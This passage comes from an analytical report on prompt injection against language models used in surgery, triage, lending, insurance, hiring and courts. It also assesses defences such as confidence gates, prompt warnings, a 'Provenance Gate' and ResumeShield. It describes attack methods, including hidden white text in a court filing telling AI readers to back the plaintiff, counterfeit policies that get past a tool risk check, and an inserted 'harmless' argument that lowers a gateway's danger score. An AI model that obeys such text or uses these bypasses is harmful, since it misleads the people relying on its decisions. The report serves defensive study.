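Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested attacks meant to cause both errors. They used 100 short surgical videos and eight tasks, such as spotting a polyp or a gauze sponge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of the four models, at 80% without an attack. Its accuracy fell to 45% when the attack was in the prompt and to 50% when the attack text stayed on screen throughout the video. The other three models fell to between 16% and 26%. Text that appeared only briefly reduced accuracy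 less.

For bleeding, the researchers used ten videos that showed it and ten that didn't, and added text that falsely indicated the opposite.

| Model | Bleeding present: correct before and after | Bleeding absent: correct before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% → 77% | 90% → 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% → 57% | 73% → 20% |
| o4-mini-high | 80% → 50% | 97% → 50% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100% → 42% | 70% → 3% |

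In this test, causing a false alarm was at least as easy as hiding real bleeding, though ten videos of each kind are too few to say much about the difference. A surgeon watching the same video can see whether there is blood, so a false alarm might be only a distraction. Hidden bleeding is more dangerous if the surgical team relies on the alert.

When the text looked like ordinary information from the recording device, o4-mini-high did just as badly as with the conspicuous version, but both Gemini models mostly ignored the disguised text.

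Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to describe the colour, flow, source and quantity of the blood before giving a verdict. Under attack, the models got these intermediate steps wrong too, and the researchers conclude that the text disrupts a model's perception instead of merely overriding its final answer. This doesn't quite follow, because the false text was on screen from the start. A model could have accepted the text's conclusion and then described the blood to match, much as a resume screener in the experiments by Roy and colleagues rewrote its reasons to fit a changed decision. Describing the steps raised Qwen's accuracy on the bleeding videos under attack from 42% to 67%, but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

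### Emergency triage

Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is closer to the laptop claim, because patients describe their own symptoms and may exaggerate a little to be seen sooner, probably without thinking of it as an attack. Most emergency visits fall into the middle categories, where a small change in urgency can make a large difference to the wait, according to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*.

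There is good evidence that wording can affect a model's decisions even when nobody is trying to deceive it. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models with practising doctors on more than 6,000 clinical scenarios, changing details that shouldn't affect the recommendation. Changes of tone or of the patient's gender affected the models more than the doctors. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and the changes made this worse. If the same happened in a real emergency department, it would mainly harm the other patients waiting for care.

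Models also make many triage errors without being attacked. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with doctors on 39,375 past cases from a hospital in Thessaloniki. The best models chose the same urgency level as the doctor in 61.7% of cases. Some of the disagreements may have been the doctor's error. An attack success rate measured only on cases where the model agreed with the doctor would exclude more than a third of these patients.

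An overall success rate can also hide how serious the errors are. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of medical prompt injection, notes that such rates often combine answers that merely follow the attacker's formatting with answers that could seriously harm a patient. It also cites Kirch et al. (2025) as evidence that adversarial framing can affect triage.

Researchers could measure the risk from patients themselves by searching for wording that raises the model's urgency rating on real triage notes while keeping the symptoms the same. They would then need to find out whether a nurse who sees the rating accepts it.

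### Loans, insurance and fraud

The experiments on Jev didn't involve a working system at a bank or insurer. The nearest results are from Li, Huang and colleagues, who ran tests on phishing, a kind of fraud, and from Zhang, Cui and colleagues, whose study of gain and loss wording included investment decisions but no attacker.

Attacks on conventional credit-scoring models are older than attacks on language models, and they work differently. A conventional model typically takes a fixed list of numbers, like income, debts and missed payments, and the attacker has to change one of them. The lender can often check that number against a payslip or a credit record. A language model can also read sentences, so an applicant can leave every number unchanged and argue about what the numbers mean.

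An applicant could also try to replace the lender's rule. In *Jev as a judge*, Frichette and Al-Kassar (2026) showed that counterfeit classification policies, or fake rules for sorting cases, can steer Jev's decisions. They also used such policies to get past a risk check on the tools that software agents use in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. In Wang and colleagues' formula, D* = R(F), an applicant who invents a salary falsifies the facts F, while one who supplies a counterfeit policy falsifies the rule R. The hidden notice about relaxed job requirements in the resume experiments worked in much the same way as a counterfeit policy.

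An applicant's attempt to supply new lending rules should be easier to block than a false salary, because the lender knows its own rules and has no reason to accept others. But the model has to be able to distinguish the lender's rules from the applicant's. Datadog, which published the test, sells security software, and its demonstration on software agents doesn't show how often the same trick would work on a loan application.

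Lenders should also be careful with flip rates from benchmarks, because a lender's threshold may be far from 0.5. Suppose a lender earns $500 on a loan that the customer repays and loses $9,500 on one that the customer doesn't. If the probability of default is p, the expected profit is

500(1 − p) − 9,500p = 500 − 10,000p

which is positive only when p is below 0.05. An applicant at 0.07 doesn't get the loan, but one at 0.04 does. If the model has to answer whether the applicant will default, its answer is "no" at both probabilities, so a study that counts flips at 0.5 would miss the change. Moving from 0.07 to 0.04 takes a shift of about 0.6 in the gap between the model's scores, less than the 0.8 that flipped the laptop claim. The same problem arises in medicine if doctors order further tests at a low probability of cancer.

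A lender could get better evidence by rewording applicants' statements in old applications, running them through the model again and counting how many applications cross the lender's actual threshold. For approved loans, it also knows who repaid. Wrong refusals are harder to count, because a lender seldom finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Insurers have a similar difficulty with fraud they never detected.

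### Hidden instructions in a court filing

In July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer asked Connecticut's Superior Court to find the defendant in default, meaning that the defendant had failed to take a required step. Tiny white text on the filing's white background instructed any AI model reading the filing to agree with it and to work towards undoing the chief clerk's earlier refusal of a default. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes the court's description of the hidden text.

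The court found the text and ordered the plaintiff to explain why it shouldn't impose sanctions. The plaintiff then hid more text in the reply, this time nonsense. On the morning of the hearing, the plaintiff put a greeting and a link to a video in two more documents.

At the hearing, the plaintiff described the original instructions as an audit to find out whether anyone was reading the filings, since some of the court's orders had contained only the word "denied". The plaintiff said the later messages were a joke. The audit explanation resembles the excuse of the author who called a hidden prompt a trap for lazy peer reviewers, and it is no more convincing, because the plaintiff used the instructions to request a favorable ruling. The court replied that it gives people without lawyers some latitude but that they still have to follow the rules.

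The court's quoted findings establish that the plaintiff hid the instructions, but not that an AI tool read them or that they changed a decision. Techdirt reports that lawyers in a Brazilian labour court were fined for a similar attempt earlier in the year.

Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, warned in 2025 that hidden instructions could bias AI systems that summarize legal briefs, check whether filings follow the rules, or do triage. A judge who reads a biased summary still makes the decision, as does an editor who reads an inflated AI review. An automatic check is more like the insurer's system, because it could delay a valid filing or pass a defective one before a judge sees it.

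In court, the opposing party also reads the filing and can object, a protection that insurers usually lack. This helps least with requests for a default, where the opponent may not be taking part. In the Connecticut case, the defendant was taking part and had filed a motion to strike.

Proving that hidden text had influenced a court would require the same kind of information as in peer review, starting with whether anyone gave the filing to an AI tool. Lawyers have informally tested some models with hidden instructions, and according to Techdirt, some flagged the instructions but others didn't.

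## What protects an automated decision?

A common safeguard is the confidence gate, where software acts on a model's confident answers and sends the rest to a person. This works reasonably well when nobody is trying to mislead the model, because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. But an attacker can make the model confident in wrong answers or unsure of right ones.

### Confidence gates under attack

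Hu and colleagues tested a confidence gate at 0.8, a value from one of TypeSafe's examples. They attacked requests that Jev had answered correctly with a confidence of at least 0.8, using the twelve kinds of edit in their benchmark. They used only choice and score questions, because Jev doesn't return a separate confidence for yes/no questions. The table converts some of their results into cases per 1,000 requests.

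| Edit | Sent to people | Executed automatically | Executed and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 994 | 0 |
| All twelve kinds together | 413 | 587 | 138 |
| Paraphrasing a sentence | 142 | 858 | 4 |
| Adding a third party's opinion | 628 | 372 | 153 |
| Adding a flawed argument | 667 | 333 | 272 |
| Adding a direct command | 579 | 421 | 413 |

Without an attack, the software would act on nearly all of these requests and get every one right. Under attack, it sends 413 to people and acts on 587, of which about 138 are wrong. These figures are averages across attacks, including edits that rarely work. When the attack is a direct command, nearly all the decisions the software still acts on are wrong.

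Even these figures may overstate the gate's protection, because the search stopped once an answer was wrong by a modest margin and didn't try to make it confident. Wang and colleagues tested an attack that could adapt to a gate. Their gate sent yes/no probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 to a person, along with any other answer whose confidence was below 0.8. It caught 48 of the 75 attacks that had worked on Jev without protection. When they ran the attack again with the gate in place, it succeeded on 13 of 60 cases, compared with 21 before, a much smaller improvement than the first test suggested.

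The protection also depends on the model. Birur and colleagues applied a confidence gate at 0.85 to their seven models. An attacker could change between 0.3% and 4.9% of confident decisions to equally usable wrong answers, ones that also passed the gate, on four models, including both versions of Jev. The share was about 20% on GPT-6 Luna and Decider 4B, and nearly 90% on GLiNER2.5. High confidence gave little protection on GPT-6 Luna, where attacks succeeded 84% of the time even on the quarter of cases with the widest margins. On Jev, the success rate fell from 62% on the narrowest margins to 21% on the widest.

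Some systems have a threshold but nobody to send doubtful cases to. One is Agentgateway, which rejects requests that Jev scores at 2 or more for danger. Hu and colleagues tested it with a well-known jailbreak. The gateway rejected the unchanged request all three times, with a score of 2.5. When they inserted an argument that the request was harmless, the score fell below 1.9 in all three trials, and the gateway forwarded the request. They had found the argument while attacking a different question, so they did not need to practise on the gateway.

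### Errors or workload

An operator can make the gate stricter. With a gate at 0.99, Jev's answers led to automatic action on 377 of every 1,000 attacked requests, about 30 of them wrongly, and the other 623 went to people for review. That is 108 fewer wrong actions and 210 more reviews than with a gate at 0.8. The comparison is rough because each test used only requests that had cleared its own gate before the attack, so the stricter test started with easier requests.

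A confidence gate sends answers below a set confidence level to staff. Under attack, right and wrong answers overlap in confidence, so raising the threshold to catch more wrong answers also sends more right ones to staff. No gate can catch a wrong answer given with full confidence. In the question about disposable virtual cards, for example, a direct command moved Jev to the wrong category with a confidence of 1.00.

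Cases that nobody attacked also add to the workload. The gate that Wang and colleagues tested would have sent 56 of 216 correct, unattacked decisions (26%) to a person. Hu and colleagues' figure is much lower, at 6 in 1,000, because they had already removed the cases where Jev was unsure.

Whether a stricter gate saves money depends heavily on how common attacks are, which an insurer rarely knows. Suppose a review costs the insurer $5, a wrong payment costs $800, and raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.99 sends another 10% of honest claims to staff. If 100 of 100,000 claims are attacks, the stricter gate saves roughly $8,600 by preventing about 11 wrong payments, but adds about 10,000 reviews, which cost $50,000. If 1,000 of the claims are attacks, it saves about $86,000, which is more than the added reviews cost.

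Attackers can also exploit the review queue. Birur and colleagues found that failed attacks still lowered confidence below 0.85 in 66% to 91% of the confident decisions attacked, depending on the model. A stricter gate makes the queue easier to exploit.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

All of this assumes that the person who receives a case decides it correctly. People often give too much weight to a computer's recommendation, a tendency known as *automation bias*. A related effect is *anchoring*, in which the first answer someone sees pulls their judgement towards it.

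*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model's suggestions affected 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with the model's estimates shown. The model improved their performance overall, but its wrong suggestions turned correct answers into wrong ones at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. The model's estimate influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

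Half of the images came with a time limit. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the errors larger and the anchoring stronger. An attacker who floods the review queue with uncertain cases leaves reviewers less time for each one, which may make them rely more on the model.

Clinicians made worse treatment decisions when they saw a model's wrong suggestions, according to a study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025). *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested 259 hospital clinicians on choosing treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. For diagnoses that the model mostly got wrong, clinicians working without it made the right treatment decision 62% of the time, compared with 50% for clinicians who saw its predictions.

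Hiding the model's answer when a case goes to review may only partly help. Jabbour and colleagues tried this with a second group of clinicians, who saw a message that the model was deferring to them. Their accuracy partly recovered, but they left more patients without a needed treatment than clinicians working without a model did. Perhaps some of them took the missing answer as a sign that nothing was wrong. A note that the model couldn't decide might similarly push an insurer's reviewers toward approval or rejection.

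An older experiment with images, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), found that telling people the model had deferred a case helped, but that also showing them its uncertain prediction could hurt. The researchers warned that this might not hold for other tasks or for experts, and the clinicians' results suggest the warning was justified. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that automation bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

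*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. It also suggests requiring reviewers to give a written reason whether they agree or disagree with the model, keeping workloads low enough for them to think, and checking a sample of the cases where they agreed for rubber-stamping. These measures make sense for an insurer, though they remove some of the savings that led it to automate.

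None of these experiments involved an attacker. A person reviewing an attacked claim reads the attacker's text as well as the model's verdict, and an argument that persuaded the model might also persuade a tired reviewer. The model's written reasons are a poor check, since models screening resumes changed their reasons to match a manipulated decision. It is unclear how often reviewers would notice the manipulation, as it is for journal editors who receive an inflated AI review.

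### Telling the model to distrust outside text

Another approach is to change the prompt so that the model gives less weight to text from outsiders. Wang and colleagues tested four versions on Jev. In one, they told the model that the comments were unverified opinions that must not affect its answer. In two others, they marked the comments and told the model not to trust the marked text. One of these enclosed the comments in special symbols, and the other replaced every space in them with a marker. In the last version, they repeated the question after the comments.

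They first replayed the 75 comment attacks that had worked without any defence. They then reran the whole attack on a subset of cases with each defence in place, so that the search could adapt to it.

| Defence | Replayed attacks blocked | Successful attacks before and after the defence, when the attack could adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about the comments | 41 of 75 (55%) | 20 → 14 of 59 |
| Symbols around the comments | 43 of 75 (57%) | 20 → 14 of 59 |
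| Marker in place of every space | 37 of 75 (49%) | 21 → 16 of 60 |
| Question repeated at the end | 31 of 75 (41%) | 21 → 13 of 59 |

The defences blocked 41% to 57% of the replayed attacks, but reduced the number of successful adaptive attacks by only 24% to 38%. The adaptive results rest on small numbers, so the differences between the four defences mean little, but all four reduced the attack's success. They had little effect on accuracy when there was no attack. Jev got 219 of 300 cases right with no defence and between 214 and 220 with one. Adding a warning therefore does little harm, as long as nobody relies on it to stop attacks.

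Warnings were less useful on the five other models. The warning about unverified opinions blocked 2 of 57 replayed attacks on Strands and 3 of 52 on the smallest version of Kev. The best defence also differed between models. Replacing the spaces worked best on three of the five but worst, or jointly worst, on the largest version of Kev. An insurer that changes its model would have to retest its prompt.

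Testing a defense by replaying old attacks overstates its protection because the attacker found them on an undefended model. Some of these attacks fail once the prompt changes, but the attacker can query the model again, find which comments still shift its answer and build on those.

The deeper problem is that the model still reads the comments. A warning adds more text to the same input, and the model has to weigh it against the argument it is supposed to ignore. These defences also come mostly from work on injected commands, where the model can look for an order it shouldn't follow. A fact-invariant comment instead interprets facts the model has to consider anyway, so to follow the warning, the model would have to disregard reasoning it had just read.

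Wang and colleagues got somewhat better results by using Jev to filter out comments that tried to change or reinterpret the decision rule. This blocked 49 of the 75 replayed attacks, but an adaptive attack still succeeded on 8 of 60 cases. The filter had caught 46 of 51 comments that reframed the criterion, so in six of those eight cases the successful comments used other kinds of argument.

### The Provenance Gate

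Wang and colleagues therefore designed a defence that doesn't depend on the model's judgement of the comments. The *Provenance Gate* lets a decision change only if the model reaches the new decision without any text from unauthorised people. ("Provenance" means where something comes from.)

To see how the gate works, suppose the insurer's record of the laptop claim consists of the policy and a loss adjuster's report. Adjusters may add facts to the file, while everyone else can only comment.

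1. The software asks the model to decide from the record alone. The probability of "high risk" is 0.62, so the decision is to refuse the claim.
2. The claimant's brother adds a comment, and the software asks again with everything in the file. The probability falls to 0.41, which would mean paying.
3. The software removes all the unauthorised text and obtains a decision from what is left. Since no adjuster has added anything, the input is the same as in step 1 and the software can reuse that answer.
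4. The software acts on the decision from step 3. Because step 2 gave a different one, the comment alone must have caused the change, so the software holds the change back and reports it.

If an adjuster had verified a plumber's invoice, the invoice would still be in the file at step 3. With a probability of 0.30 there, the claim would be paid regardless of what the brother had written.

The software has to carry out step 3 even when the decision seems unchanged. For example, the model might first score a claim at 0.35. An adjuster then reports that the invoice is a forgery, which should raise the score to 0.70, but a comment arriving at the same time holds it down to 0.45. The decision is "pay" both times, so a gate that reacted only to changes would miss the problem. Without the comment, the score is 0.70 and the software refuses the claim.

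Along with the question in step 3, the software asks the model whether any authorised entry changes the decision rule rather than the facts. If an authorised entry has changed the decision, the gate accepts the change only if the model's probability of answering "no" is at least 0.5. Otherwise, a person decides. A person also decides if the answer in step 3 lies exactly on the decision boundary.

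### What the gate guarantees

Nothing an unauthorised person writes can affect the gate's output. The output is either the decision from step 3 or a referral to a person, and both depend only on the answers in steps 1 and 3 and the check for rule changes. The software obtains all of these from inputs without unauthorised text. The model reads the comments only in step 2, and its answer there determines only whether the software reports an attempt. Even if an adaptive attacker changes that answer, the claim is handled the same way.

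In the replay, the gate stopped all 75 attacks on Jev and every attack on the five other models. The guarantee, if it holds, already implies this result, so the replay only confirms that the software works. Testing whether the gate let legitimate changes through was more informative. On the 18 records whose correct answers a program determined, the gate accepted every authorised change of fact on Jev. On the smallest version of Kev, it held back or referred 45.5% of them, because the model was bad at distinguishing new facts from new rules.

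The guarantee also doesn't make the decisions correct. If the model misreads the record, the gate returns the misreading. In the same test, no manipulation got through the gate, but the largest version of Kev still got only 75% of cases right.

The software needs at most one extra query, and none when no authorised entries have arrived, assuming it already queries the model before and after new entries. At Jev's prices, an extra query on a short claim costs a tiny fraction of a cent.

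The protection comes from keeping a record of who wrote each comment. Comments by unauthorised people can't change the outcome, so the software could delete them all and reach the same decisions for less money. The second query is useful mainly for alerting the insurer that somebody has written something that would have flipped the decision.

### The cheap-talk argument

Wang and colleagues use the theory of cheap talk to justify ignoring everything outsiders say. They take the theory from a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. According to the theory, a receiver who can't verify a sender's messages does best to ignore them if the two have different enough interests.

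The reason is clearest in terms of odds. After reading a message, the insurer should update its estimate of fraud as follows:

new odds of fraud = old odds × P(message | fraud) / P(message | honest)

The two probabilities are how likely a fraudulent and an honest claimant are to send that message. Suppose one claim in ten is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 9. Anyone can write "this was obviously an accident". If both kinds of claimant are equally likely to write it, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. But if 80% of honest claimants can produce a verified invoice and only 10% of fraudulent ones can, receiving one makes the fraction 1/8 and the odds fall to 1 to 72.

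A model that pays a claim because of the first message is relying on something that carries no information, and fraudulent claimants can exploit that. This is a good reason to ignore bare assurances. It is a weaker reason to ignore comments that reason from the record, because a reader can check the reasoning. If someone points out that the model has overlooked the date on the adjuster's report, the comment is useful no matter who wrote it or why.

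The gate also holds back that comment. Unless an authorised reviewer reads the comments and corrects the file, the insurer avoids manipulated decisions but leaves mistakes uncorrected.

### Where the gate doesn't help

The gate depends on correct source labels. The attack by Xu and colleagues inserts unlabelled sentences into the record, and the gate would treat these as trusted facts. It would also accept a false report from a bribed adjuster, or from someone who had stolen an adjuster's password. The software therefore has to record the author of each piece of text when it arrives, because nobody can reliably work this out later from the text.

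The guarantee also requires the model to give the same answer to the same input, but Jev's answers vary slightly. An attacker can't control this noise through comments, but the noise can cause false alarms or change the decision in step 3. Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer would reduce the problem but require more model calls.

The most important limit is that some decisions depend on a document written by the person who benefits, such as a claimant's statement. If the insurer labels the statement as authorised, the gate doesn't protect the decision from an attack inside it, but labelling it as unauthorised leaves the model with almost nothing to judge. Resumes and scientific papers have the same problem.

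### Protecting a resume screener

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) presents an open-source defence for language models that screen resumes. The software first keeps only the text that a reader would see on the page, then removes invisible or disguised characters, and then blanks out phrases that look like instructions to the screener. The fourth step is *channel separation*, in which the software puts the remaining text between fixed markers and the employer instructs the model to treat everything between them as data. The software also deletes any copies of the markers from the resume, so the applicant can't close the section early.

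Barach tested this on 104 artificial documents, 72 of which contained injected instructions. All 72 attacks worked without a defence, 12 worked with the three cleaning steps, and none worked with channel separation alone.

That last result is much weaker than it sounds, because Barach tested a simple program instead of a language model. The program was built to follow instructions outside the markers and ignore those inside, so channel separation stopped every attack by design. Barach acknowledges this and expects the true attack success rate to be above zero, but argues that separation should still be more effective than cleaning. That doesn't follow, because if a model ignored the markers, separation alone would stop no attacks, while cleaning would still remove the hidden text.

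In tests on real models, markers protected some models much better than others. Wang and colleagues put similar symbols around comments, which blocked 43 of 75 replayed attacks on Jev but only 2 of 29 on Laya. In resume tests by Roy and colleagues, a warning combined with a marker in place of every space made MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro follow embedded instructions far less often, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following them. Channel separation is easy to add and worth having, but an employer would need to test it on its own model.

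Comparing a document's visible text with the text that software extracts from it is more dependable than channel separation (keeping instructions separate from data), because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Software can remove hidden text before the model reads it, whether that text is a command or a list of invented skills. Channel separation doesn't stop the invented skills, because the model is supposed to read them as data.

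ResumeShield also flags suspicious resumes, and it caught 68 of the 72 attacks. The four it missed were all reworded instructions in visible text. Barach calls this a dilemma for the attacker, because the software may detect hidden text and a recruiter may read visible text. But a recruiter can only notice visible text by opening the file, and may never open a resume that the software rejects or one of hundreds that it approves.

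The tool raised no false alarms on 32 clean resumes, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. Even at a rate of 2%, if 100 of 10,000 applicants hid text, the tool would also flag about 200 honest people. Barach sensibly recommends that a person review flagged resumes instead of the system rejecting them automatically. The tool's first version can't read PDF or Word files, the usual formats for resumes. However, the detectors that Zhang and colleagues ran on real applications show that such a comparison is possible for PDFs.

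None of this stops an applicant from lying in visible text or wording the truth to suit the model. For those cases, the employer can at least make its criteria explicit by stating thresholds and defining each option, as Wang and colleagues advise, though this advice is untested.

An employer could go further and use the model only to label each required qualification as present, absent or unclear, then let ordinary code decide who makes the shortlist. An applicant then can't get a requirement waived by manipulating the model, because the code applies the requirements. In the support system described in AI Engineer's talk, code likewise enforces the refund limit.

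The model can still fill in the checklist incorrectly. Roy and colleagues removed the evidence for required qualifications from resumes and had four models fill in such a checklist. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the removals, but MiniMax-M3 detected only 26%. Yet when MiniMax-M3 gave each resume an overall score instead, its average score fell for 13 of the 14 jobs after three removals. A checklist gives a recruiter something specific to verify, such as whether the resume mentions database experience, but the employer still has to ask for proof of any qualification that matters.

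### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act will make some of these safeguards legal duties for systems it classes as *high-risk*. These include systems that filter job applications, assess people's creditworthiness or sort emergency patients by urgency, and some that assist judges. In insurance, the high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a tool that handles claims for damaged laptops would probably fall outside it. The list doesn't mention peer review.

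Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Their developers must take measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. A comment written to flip a decision fits that description, even if the comment contains no command. The article sets no maximum attack success rate, so it is unclear whether a warning in the prompt would be enough to comply.

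Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also names automation bias and requires that the system's design help them stay aware of it. The experiments with pathologists and clinicians suggest that awareness alone may not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that oversight depends first on how an organisation arranges the work, and only then on screen design. For example, a reviewer who has thirty seconds per case doesn't offer much protection, even with the right to overrule the model.

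These duties don't apply yet. The original deadline for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it a few days beforehand through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new deadline is 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.
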